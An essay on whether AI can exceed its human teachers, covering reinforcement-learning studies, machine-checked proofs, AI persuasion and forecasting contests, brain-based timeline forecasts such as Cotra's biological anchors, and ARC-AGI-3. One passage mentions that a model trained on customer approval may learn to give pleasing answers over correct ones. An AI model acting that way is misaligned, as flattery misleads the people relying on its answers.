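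In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after such training. The models with the training did better when given one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more of the problems when given hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. For example, a model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts will usually fail on the first try but has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries.

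Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied a month later with a small model they had trained for much longer and on more varied tasks. It solved some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts the original was given. Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected to how Yue's group counted successes, because a model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. When they counted only answers with sound reasoning, models with the extra training still did better.

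The answer may well depend on how long developers train a model and what they train it on. These experiments also used models much weaker than those of 2026. Even if Yue and colleagues are right, their finding does not mean that a model can't surpass the people it learned from. A model that used to solve a problem in 2% of its attempts and now solves it nearly every time could easily have overtaken teachers who solve it half the time.

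### Checking answers by machine

A reliable checker makes a model's rare successes useful even without further training. Suppose one in a thousand of a model's proofs is correct. In 5,000 independent attempts, the model has a 99.3% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which the checker can pick out. Taking a vote among the attempts would be useless, because nearly all of them would be wrong.

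Mathematicians have such a checker in Lean, a programming language in which they can write a proof in enough detail for a small program to verify every step. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, since a mistake in a definition can make a hard theorem trivial. DeepMind used Lean to train its program AlphaProof, which practised on formal problems and kept the proofs that passed. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

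Most work has no equivalent of Lean. Software tests catch some errors and miss others, and no program can determine whether a tax reform is wise. A company can measure whether customers like an answer, but a model trained on that measure may learn to give pleasing answers instead of correct ones. Machines should therefore surpass their teachers most easily in fields where checking an answer takes little effort.

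### New mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is such a field, and recent results there directly test the ceiling. In July 2025, Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch corrected the set between the two scores, so they are not strictly comparable, but the correction can hardly explain most of the rise.

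These problems come from many branches of mathematics, so probably no single mathematician could match that score. But people wrote the problems and knew the answers, so even a perfect score would not show that a machine can do anything that no person can.

Unsolved problems are a better test, and trying a system on a fixed list of them is more informative than announcing one success, because the failures are counted too. In January 2026 Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing a system on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Mathematicians graded 200 of the system's candidate answers and found 137 fundamentally wrong. Many others were correct only under a reading of the problem that missed its point. Thirteen problems had good answers, but somebody had already published solutions to eight of them. The other five answers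 seemed new. Feng and colleagues thought these problems had probably stayed open because few people had noticed them, not because they were hard.

Much larger claims followed on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Next Web reports that they include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with how prime numbers are distributed, and a proof of one special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many come with Lean proofs, which are strong evidence that those results are correct, provided the formal statements express the intended results. Other mathematicians have not had time to check the rest, and OpenAI says that results without a formal proof could contain errors. The number of manuscripts may differ from the number of theorems, and not every correct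 result is necessarily new or important.

A single correct result that no teacher had is enough to refute the claim that machines cannot surpass the people who teach them. The case against that claim therefore does not depend on these manuscripts. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is one such result, and anyone with algebra software can check it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) gives another example, the disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry by one of OpenAI's models.

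A machine could produce a new theorem without reasoning better than the best mathematicians, by trying an enormous number of ordinary ideas. As Chalmers noted, machines no cleverer than people could still achieve far more by working faster, so a limit on the quality of each idea need not limit the results much.

### When people are already close to the best possible

Machines could get past the imitation ceiling and still stop near human level on some tasks, those where people already do about as well as any system could. The best score any system could get on a task is its task ceiling, which depends on chance and missing information. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, no person or machine can call more than 60% of the tosses correctly in the long run, and a person can reach 60% by always saying "heads".

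The imitation ceiling depends on how good the teachers are, and learning in another way can remove it. A task ceiling limits how well any person or machine can do the task, however they learned. It therefore keeps machines from doing much better than people only on tasks where people have nearly reached it.

Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, discusses the causes of such ceilings. Every forecast starts from imperfect measurements, and in a system like the weather, small errors grow over time. If the errors double every day, forecasting ten days further ahead requires measurements about a thousand times more precise. Extra intelligence cannot replace those measurements. Human history may be even harder to predict. Sotala cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who consider long-term political forecasting practically impossible.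 They ask how anyone could have foreseen the course of the twentieth century if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female.

Sotala accepts these limits but argues that people may be far below them. His evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Tetlock calls its most accurate participants superforecasters. Most of them had no special knowledge of the subjects, yet they outperformed professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data. They also predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead.

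The contest used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the stated probabilities, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.08 if it happens and 1.28 if it doesn't, while one who always says 50% scores 0.5. In the first year the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. So the ordinary forecasters were well short of the task ceiling, and the analysts presumably were too. The contest could not show whether the superforecasters had reached it.

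Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists, think that trained people are close to the limit in some important fields. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they agree that machines are far better than people at chess, but they put this down to human slowness and expect it to matter in few real-world tasks. They make two predictions:

- AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.
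- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the predictions are not fully precise, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as impatience. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that speed is not the only human limitation that matters. For example, it says people got stuck at about 40% accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins, while DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. AlphaFold learned from shapes that scientists had measured in laboratories, so it learned partly from nature, and the accuracy of people's predictions at the time did not limit it.

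### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, have since compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group had a neutral chat about something else.

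The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than the neutral chat did, and AI moved opinions another 4.6 points. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Coaching helped the debaters at most a little. The 43 who spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place were still 4.1 points behind it afterwards.

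The AI lost its whole advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to messages of about the same length and delay as theirs. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, whereas the unrestricted AI produced about 294 words in under a second. With the limits, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims seemed to be about as persuasive as accurate ones. So the AI could fit more argument into the time, but it was not clearly better at arguing than the debaters.

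In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These results don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and very little by giving a few pence to charity. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, on the grounds that people often donate willingly. We still don't know whether AI is better than a skilled fraudster at getting people to hand over their savings, and it would be hard to test this ethically.

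But the results do count against the reasoning behind the prediction. If trained persuaders were close to the limit of persuasion, nothing should have moved similar people one and a half times as far. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that human slowness was irrelevant to most tasks, but here it seems to account for the whole gap.

The advantage may be smaller outside the laboratory. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. All the conversations were in writing and between strangers, so a trusted friend or a politician speaking in person might still do better than AI.

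### Forecasting

Forecasting tests the other prediction more directly. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), a platform that collects and scores predictions, announced that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI but that on current trends AI would pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants that no AI had won before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

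The leading forecasting systems combine ordinary language models with programs that make them divide up a question, gather evidence and debate the answer. They can do far more research than a person has time for. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, mentions that Preseen's system read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. Developers can also give a system only old data, see how well it predicts what happened next, adjust it and repeat the test. People can't practise this way, because they can't forget how things turned out. These systems therefore learn from outcomes as well as from human writing.

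But one contest is weak evidence, because luck affects who wins. *Tetlock Among the Machines* compares results like these to exhibition matches, and adds that top human forecasters already use AI in their research. Also, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about geopolitical events and allowed for teams, while the Cup covers many subjects and ranks individual entrants.

In July 2026, a larger comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically detectable difference between the best AI systems and superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, ForecastBench. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, disputes what this means. Its *Not So Fast* points out that some questions include the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on events, and that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the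 prices it was shown. The model may simply have copied those prices.

*The copier line* examines 423,396 forecasts made by 527 entries on questions of this type. Of those entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did reliably better. Matching the market is impressive, but it does not show that a system knows anything beyond what is known by the people betting money on their opinions there. Some developers have made large profits on these markets, including one who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Such profits are hard to explain by copying, though people hear about winners much more often than losers.

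AI had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters by the autumn of 2026, and it is too early to say whether it will "meaningfully outperform" them. We should expect a draw if both have reached the task ceiling, but also if AI is in the process of overtaking humans. Daniel Reeves favours the first explanation. In 2010 he and his colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on film revenues, which suggests that little else was predictable.

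The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), thinks the second explanation is about 70% likely. He argues that sport is a misleading example because leagues match teams evenly to keep games exciting. The markets beat a 50% guess by about 0.04 Brier points on sports questions, while Metaculus's professionals, who answer mostly geopolitical questions, beat it by 0.13.

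Alexander also tries to estimate how much forecasting can still improve, by supposing that AI's final lead over people will be as large as various earlier advances, such as the lead of chess programs over champions. If a good prediction market gives a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen, his figures imply that the best possible AI would give it between 54% and 62% on average. He admits that this is mostly guesswork. If it is roughly right, most of the future will remain uncertain even if machines beat the best human forecasters.

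*The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialists still think AI is worse than superforecasters at conditional forecasts, such as how a particular election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. A limit on how accurate any forecaster could be cannot explain that gap, since superforecasters already do better than AI.

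## Forecasting AI when the brain is poorly understood

Forecasters of human-level AI can't check their methods against past cases, as election forecasters can, because no such AI has existed yet. The closest precedent is the human brain, and forecasters have used it in two ways. Some estimate how much computing the brain does and ask when computers will do as much. Others ask how long scientists will take to understand the brain, and assume that human-level AI can't arrive until they do.

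AI researchers used to be pessimistic about understanding the brain. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces a poll from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College. The organisers asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. Of the 89 who answered, 29% chose "within the next 100 years or more" and 21% chose never.

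Müller and Bostrom's own survey, from 2012 and 2013, drew 170 responses. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 machines would be able to do most jobs at least as well as a typical person. About 42% listed algorithms from neuroscience among the approaches that might contribute most to building such machines, and 32.5% listed methods not yet known. The approaches respondents chose had no clear connection with the dates they gave, so those who listed neuroscience did not expect the machines to arrive later than other respondents did.

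### The complexity brake

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a "Singularity", a period of extremely fast change driven by machine intelligence, by 2045. He relied on his "law of accelerating returns", the idea that each advance in technology helps produce the next, so progress keeps speeding up. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes his estimate that the 21st century would bring 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate when he made the estimate.

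Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in a 2011 article for *Technology Review* that a "complexity brake" slows brain science. In a passage The Dish quotes, they wrote that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more", because each discovery reveals more detail that needs explaining.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lays out Allen's argument from the complexity brake. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and people could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three were unlikely by 2045. The complexity brake would slow efforts to understand the brain. Duplicating a brain requires knowing how its parts behave, which scans don't show. He thought AI research was a long way from success and expected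 it to run into a complexity brake of its own.

AI Impacts objects that Allen doesn't measure how far researchers have to go or how fast they are moving, so his argument can't support a particular date. The brake also wouldn't necessarily stop research. Suppose each new level of detail takes twice as much work as the last, and researchers' output doubles every five years. They will then reach a new level every five years, so progress will continue at a steady pace instead of accelerating.

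Kurzweil replied in the same magazine. He argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple, since the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes and only part of that concerns the brain. He also denied that software improves slowly. Computers solved one standard planning problem about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better algorithms accounted for a factor of 43,000 and faster processors for a factor of 1,000.

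Neither point settles the matter. A short design can still be very hard to find, and algorithms for a planning problem with an exact mathematical statement are unusually easy to improve. But Kurzweil was closer to the truth about algorithms. Allen was right that neuroscience would move slowly, as the state of brain mapping shows. So far, he has been wrong to expect the same of AI built from scratch, which has improved quickly without needing advances in neuroscience first. He could still be right about the date, since his deadline of 2045 is nearly two decades away.

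### Counting the brain's operations

Hans Moravec took the other approach in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second, and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. He later raised the estimate tenfold. Japan's Earth Simulator passed the original estimate in 2002, but it was nothing like a mind. This may not refute Moravec, because a heading in his book puts human equivalence 40 years away, in 2028. It does show that matching his original estimate of the brain's speed was not enough to produce a mind.

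Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that matching a brain takes 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed in 2023. He was off by a factor of roughly 100, judging by the graphics cards on sale in 2023.

Dettmers wrote in 2015 that Kurzweil's figure for the brain was much too low because it relied on the neuroscience of 2005. He claimed that knowledge in the field doubles about every year, which would mean that scientists in 2005 knew only about 0.1% of what they knew ten years later (ten doublings make a factor of 1,024). This is a poor argument for a higher figure, since new discoveries can also lower an estimate, as the compact model that later imitated a simulated neuron did.

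His warning to forecasters not to rely on brain simulations was better justified. A simulation may reproduce the brain's patterns of activity without anyone knowing what they mean. He would have been more impressed by a simulated visual system that could recognise photographs.

Dettmers concluded that a singularity this century was unlikely, based on his estimate that the brain performs about 10²¹ FLOP/s and his knowledge of high-performance computing. Yet one of the largest data centres of 2026, filled with H100 chips, would already supply about two-thirds of the computing he attributed to one brain. Dettmers still doubts that human-level AI will arrive. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he argues mainly from the limits of computer hardware and much less from the brain.

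### Biological anchors

All these forecasts compare a computer with a working adult brain and leave out the cost of training, which Ajeya Cotra tried to include. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that Open Philanthropy, the foundation that also published Carlsmith's estimate, asked her in 2020 to report on when human-level AI would arrive. Her target was "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and she asked when some project could afford to train a single model that would have that effect when run in many copies. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that her specific numbers were still very much in flux.

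She first asked how many FLOP such training would take with 2020 algorithms. Since nobody knew, she used six "anchors", each a different way of estimating the number from biology. The table gives the medians and weights listed in Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*.

| Anchor | What it compares training with | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
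| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A brain-speed model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computing done by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

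The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to follow. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by age 32. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher, partly because things people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. If 10²⁴ FLOP were enough, the largest training runs of 2020 should have had a good chance of producing transformative AI, but they didn't produce it.

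For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any moment and that the average one computed as much as a tiny worm, about 10⁴ FLOP/s. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The three "horizon" anchors carry most of the weight. They assume that the model does about as much computing as a brain while handling the same amount of information, and then multiply:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per lesson × number of lessons

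The number of lessons depends on the number of parameters, because larger networks need more data. The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model improved it. A model learning to predict the next word needs only a second or so, but one learning to run a company might need months to find out whether a decision worked. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty, since it could be anything from one second to a billion seconds.

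She then estimated when somebody could pay for the training. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing required every two to three years, and that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country. Combining all her estimates, she put the chance of transformative AI at about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

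### How the anchors have fared

In 2026 Scott Alexander returned to Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He credits her with predicting that most progress would come from more computing power, and with getting the growth in spending nearly right, but he no longer finds a median around 2050 plausible. Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which brought the model's median forward from 2053 to 2043.

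The main mistake was about how fast algorithms improve, not about the brain. In 2025 John Crox compared the forecasts with figures from Epoch AI and found that algorithms had improved by about 200% a year, whereas Cotra had assumed 30%. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months. She guessed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and by 2020 matching that network was an easy task. Cotra wrote in the report that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model.

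"Effective compute" combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms. According to Crox, it grew 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold the forecasts implied. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Getting from there to the medium-horizon anchor would take about 21 years at the slower rate and 11 at the faster one. When Crox put the new numbers into Davidson's full model, its median moved to 2030.

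Astral Codex Ten says this matches current expectations, but two forecasts can agree and both be wrong. The strongest evidence for the method is that computing has driven progress, which many people doubted in 2020.

Two critics had noticed this weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that a complicated model can depend on one or two guesses. Marius Hobbhahn objected that Cotra had treated important rates as fixed numbers, which made the forecast look more certain than it was. The choice of anchors attracted more criticism but hardly affected the forecast. The high and low anchors nearly cancel out, and keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date.

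### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) argues that no forecast of this kind can work. The date AI arrives, in his view, depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need to build one with that knowledge. He says people have good graphs only of the first. The computing required falls as knowledge grows, and AI arrives when the computing available reaches the amount required. He argues that the amount of computing the brain uses is a single figure for evolution's design, and that it measures neither the computing available nor the computing people would need.

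He compares the method to predicting that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, the power the brain uses. Nobody would make that prediction, because brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to be informative, and he thinks the same is true of computation. He is confident that a good enough designer could match a human mind with fewer operations than the brain uses, because chips carry out successive steps so much faster than neurons do.

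The analogy goes too far, because training with more computation has improved AI systems fairly predictably for over a decade, while supplying more watts to the same chip does not make a program better. Cotra also used more than the brain, drawing on what people knew about training neural networks to estimate from brain size how much computation training would take. But Yudkowsky is right that a figure for the brain can't give a date without an estimate of how fast knowledge improves, and her forecast failed on that estimate.

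He also expected researchers to find a new approach before 2050 if existing methods were too slow, so he thought the true date would probably be earlier than Cotra's. Astral Codex Ten finds that no such change had occurred by 2026, but gives him credit for the conclusion because existing methods produced results sooner than Cotra expected.

### What doubt about the brain costs in years

Carlsmith's main range for the brain's computing rate runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a ten-thousandfold difference. This sounds like hopeless ignorance, but its effect on a forecast depends on how quickly computing grows:

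years of doubt = log(10,000) / log(yearly growth)

If the computation used in the largest training runs grows fivefold (0.70 orders of magnitude) a year, developers cover four orders of magnitude in about 6 years. If it doubles every 2.5 years, they need 13.3 doublings, or about 33 years. The same ignorance about the brain then makes a forecast uncertain by more than five times as many years.

Fivefold growth a year is a little faster than the 3.6-fold growth that Astral Codex Ten reports for recent years. At 3.6-fold, covering the four orders of magnitude of uncertainty would take about 7 years. If developers stopped increasing their budgets, Cotra's price trend implies that growth would slow to a doubling every 2.5 years. They will have to stop at some point, because spending can't outgrow the economy forever. If growth slowed from fivefold a year to a doubling every 2.5 years halfway through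 the four orders of magnitude, the first half would take about 3 years and the second about 17.

The calculation also assumes that the computation needed for training rises in proportion to the brain's computing rate. In Cotra's horizon anchors it rises faster, because a larger network needs more training examples and more computation for each. If the number of examples grew in proportion to the network's size, four orders of magnitude of uncertainty about the brain would become eight about training, which corresponds to 11 years at the faster rate and 66 at the slower one.

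All of this assumes that computation is what machines lack. If they lack something else, a larger computer may help little. Early recurrent networks that could not connect distant events needed a new design, and robots that fail with unfamiliar objects may need data nobody has collected. Forecasters cannot predict from the growth rate of computing how long it will take to find such designs or collect such data.

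### The chance of a missing faculty

A sceptic may suspect that human-level AI needs some faculty that present methods can't provide, without being able to say which one. Nobody can refute a suspicion this vague, but a forecaster can give it a probability and update it as evidence comes in.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that machines lack the ability to learn unfamiliar rules, a 20% chance that they lack some other ability that nobody has named, and a 70% chance that they lack nothing essential. Researchers then build a test of learning unfamiliar rules. For each case, the forecaster estimates the chance that a machine will pass within a year. The chance is low if machines can't learn unfamiliar rules, because they could then pass only through a flaw in the test.

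| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of a pass | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can't learn unfamiliar rules | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Machines lack an unnamed faculty | 20% | 50% | 19% |
| Nothing essential is missing | 70% | 60% | 79% |

Each number in the last column is the product of the two numbers in its row (0.01, 0.10 or 0.42) divided by the sum of the three products, 0.53.

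If a machine passes the test, the probability that it lacks the named faculty falls by four-fifths. The probability that it lacks the unnamed faculty barely changes, because a machine without that faculty was almost as likely to pass as one that lacked nothing. If the unnamed faculty made no difference to the test, the probability that it was missing would rise slightly, to 22%, because the pass would have made it much less likely that the named faculty was missing instead.

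A single test is therefore unlikely to persuade a sceptic who never names the missing faculty, but many different tests can. Suppose a machine passed ten independent tests, each with the same chance of a pass as before (50% if the faculty is missing and 60% if it isn't). The probability that an unnamed faculty is missing would fall from 20% to about 4%. In practice tests resemble one another, so ten passes would reduce the probability by less.

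The possibility of a missing faculty affects the late part of a forecast more than its middle. For example, a forecaster might give human-level AI a 30% chance by 2030, 60% by 2035 and 90% by 2045 if nothing is missing. A one-in-five chance that something is missing, and will stay missing past 2045, lowers those figures to 24%, 48% and 72%. The median moves by less than three years, from about 2033 to about 2036, but the date by which human-level AI is 90% likely moves from 2045 to an unknown later date.

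### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar rules. It consists of small on-screen games without instructions. The player has to find out by trial what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. A system's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people, so a system that wins only after many more actions than people need scores poorly.

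When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best score among leading models was 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup.

The foundation published a second score for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 99.9%. The two scores came from different harnesses. A harness is the program around a model that passes it information and manages what it keeps from earlier steps. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, while the second one used features that OpenAI designed for managing the stored information. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test. The Next Web objected in a headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The foundation uses the first score, 62.7%, to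 compare Astra with other models, and says it is not claiming that Astra has general intelligence.

A bound on machines would have to hold for any machine, including a model with a well-designed memory, which is comparable to a person's notebook. The 99.9% score is therefore a fair result for testing a bound, if the harness contained no help specific to these games. The right score for comparing models is 62.7%. The dispute affects how far a forecaster updates because it bears on the chance that a machine could pass without the faculty. If the forecaster puts that chance at 40% instead of 10%, a pass lowers the probability for the named faculty only from 10% to about 7%.

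Even the lower score is good evidence that machines can learn some unfamiliar rules. In March, sceptics could cite a score near zero on a task that people find manageable, and six months later they no longer could. But the games have few possible actions and give clear feedback, so success at them is weak evidence that a machine could learn to repair an unfamiliar engine.

An earlier result shows that passing one test can reveal little about how a model will do on the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's original set of visual puzzles, but its preview version scored only 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. Anyone who took the first score as proof of general reasoning would have expected a much higher second score.

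### Forecasts in 2026

Most prominent forecasts now start from what AI systems can do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, originally based its forecasting model on measurements by the research organisation METR. METR estimates an AI model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. The group predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In a later update, the group says its dates have moved slightly earlier again, and that it has more confidence in them because its forecasting model and evidence have improved.

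The table compares this with Metaculus medians from late July 2026 and with a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in June, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Forecast | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
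| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | General AI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | General AI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

Much of the spread in the forecasts comes from differences between their milestones. An automated coder only has to write software. Unlike its weakly general system, Metaculus's general system must also control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car. The institute sets a higher standard for mental work, requiring its AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

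The institute's dates also apply only if such AI arrives this century. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that it exists. The dates imply an even chance of arrival by 2050 if it arrives this century, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40%. The 20% chance that most of the panel would not agree by 2100 includes the possibility of a missing faculty, among other reasons for a long delay.

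Definitions can't explain the whole gap, because people also disagree about how fast AI is improving. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Cotra, who now works at METR, has also underestimated it. In January she made predictions for 2026, and by early March she found those for software engineering much too conservative, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) adds that she had predicted no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She had come to think this was wrong too, though on inspection the case was less clear than she first assumed. These errors are a reason to suspect that other forecasts are also too slow, but benchmarks may be improving faster than the abilities people care about.

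None of these forecasts needs a theory of how the brain works. The AI Futures Project extrapolates from the performance and computing power of AI systems, and the other two collect people's judgments, which may or may not take the brain into account. The topics listed for the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* include company revenue, METR's measurements, a breakthrough in mathematics and the trouble AI still has running a business, but no discovery about the brain.

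## What would follow if a bound exists

Nobody can yet rule out that machines lack some essential ability. If they do, they might stay worse than people at one thing and become far better at everything else. They might instead match people at everything and stop there, or a little beyond. The bound might also be temporary and end after ten or thirty years.

### One faculty stays below human level

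Suppose machines never learn to handle unfamiliar objects, and a tenth of some job requires this. The job used to take a person ten hours. If machines do nine hours of it 100 times faster, that part now takes 5.4 minutes, but the person still needs an hour for the rest. The whole job takes 65.4 minutes, so it goes about 9 times faster. In general:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the share of the job that needs a person, and s is how much faster machines do the rest. With h = 0.1 and s = 100, the speed-up is 1/(0.1 + 0.009), or 9.2. Faster machines bring the speed-up closer to 10 but never all the way, because the person's part still takes as long as before. If half of the job needs a person, the limit is 2.

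People can often get around this limit by rearranging the work. Ten lawyers could each check a tenth of a long contract, which would cut the human part from an hour to six minutes, although nobody would have read the whole contract. The job would finish sooner but still use an hour of human labour, so output per worker can't rise more than tenfold. To raise it further, an employer has to reduce the labour itself. If a person checks only one contract in ten, the human share falls to a hundredth of the original job on average, and the average contract takes about a fifty-third of the original time, but mistakes in the other nine may go unnoticed.

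Employers can also change a task so that it no longer needs the missing ability. Warehouses put barcodes on boxes so that a scanner doesn't have to recognise the contents. Plumbing in old houses is much harder to change this way, because nobody can standardise what is behind the walls.

Workers would not necessarily benefit from being better than machines at something. If ten workers can now finish about 90 reports in the time they used to need for ten, they all keep their jobs only if customers want about 90, but if customers want 30, four workers are enough. People who lose their jobs elsewhere would also compete for the work machines can't do. Nearly everyone can pick up an unfamiliar object, so this ability might not earn a high wage even if no machine ever had it.

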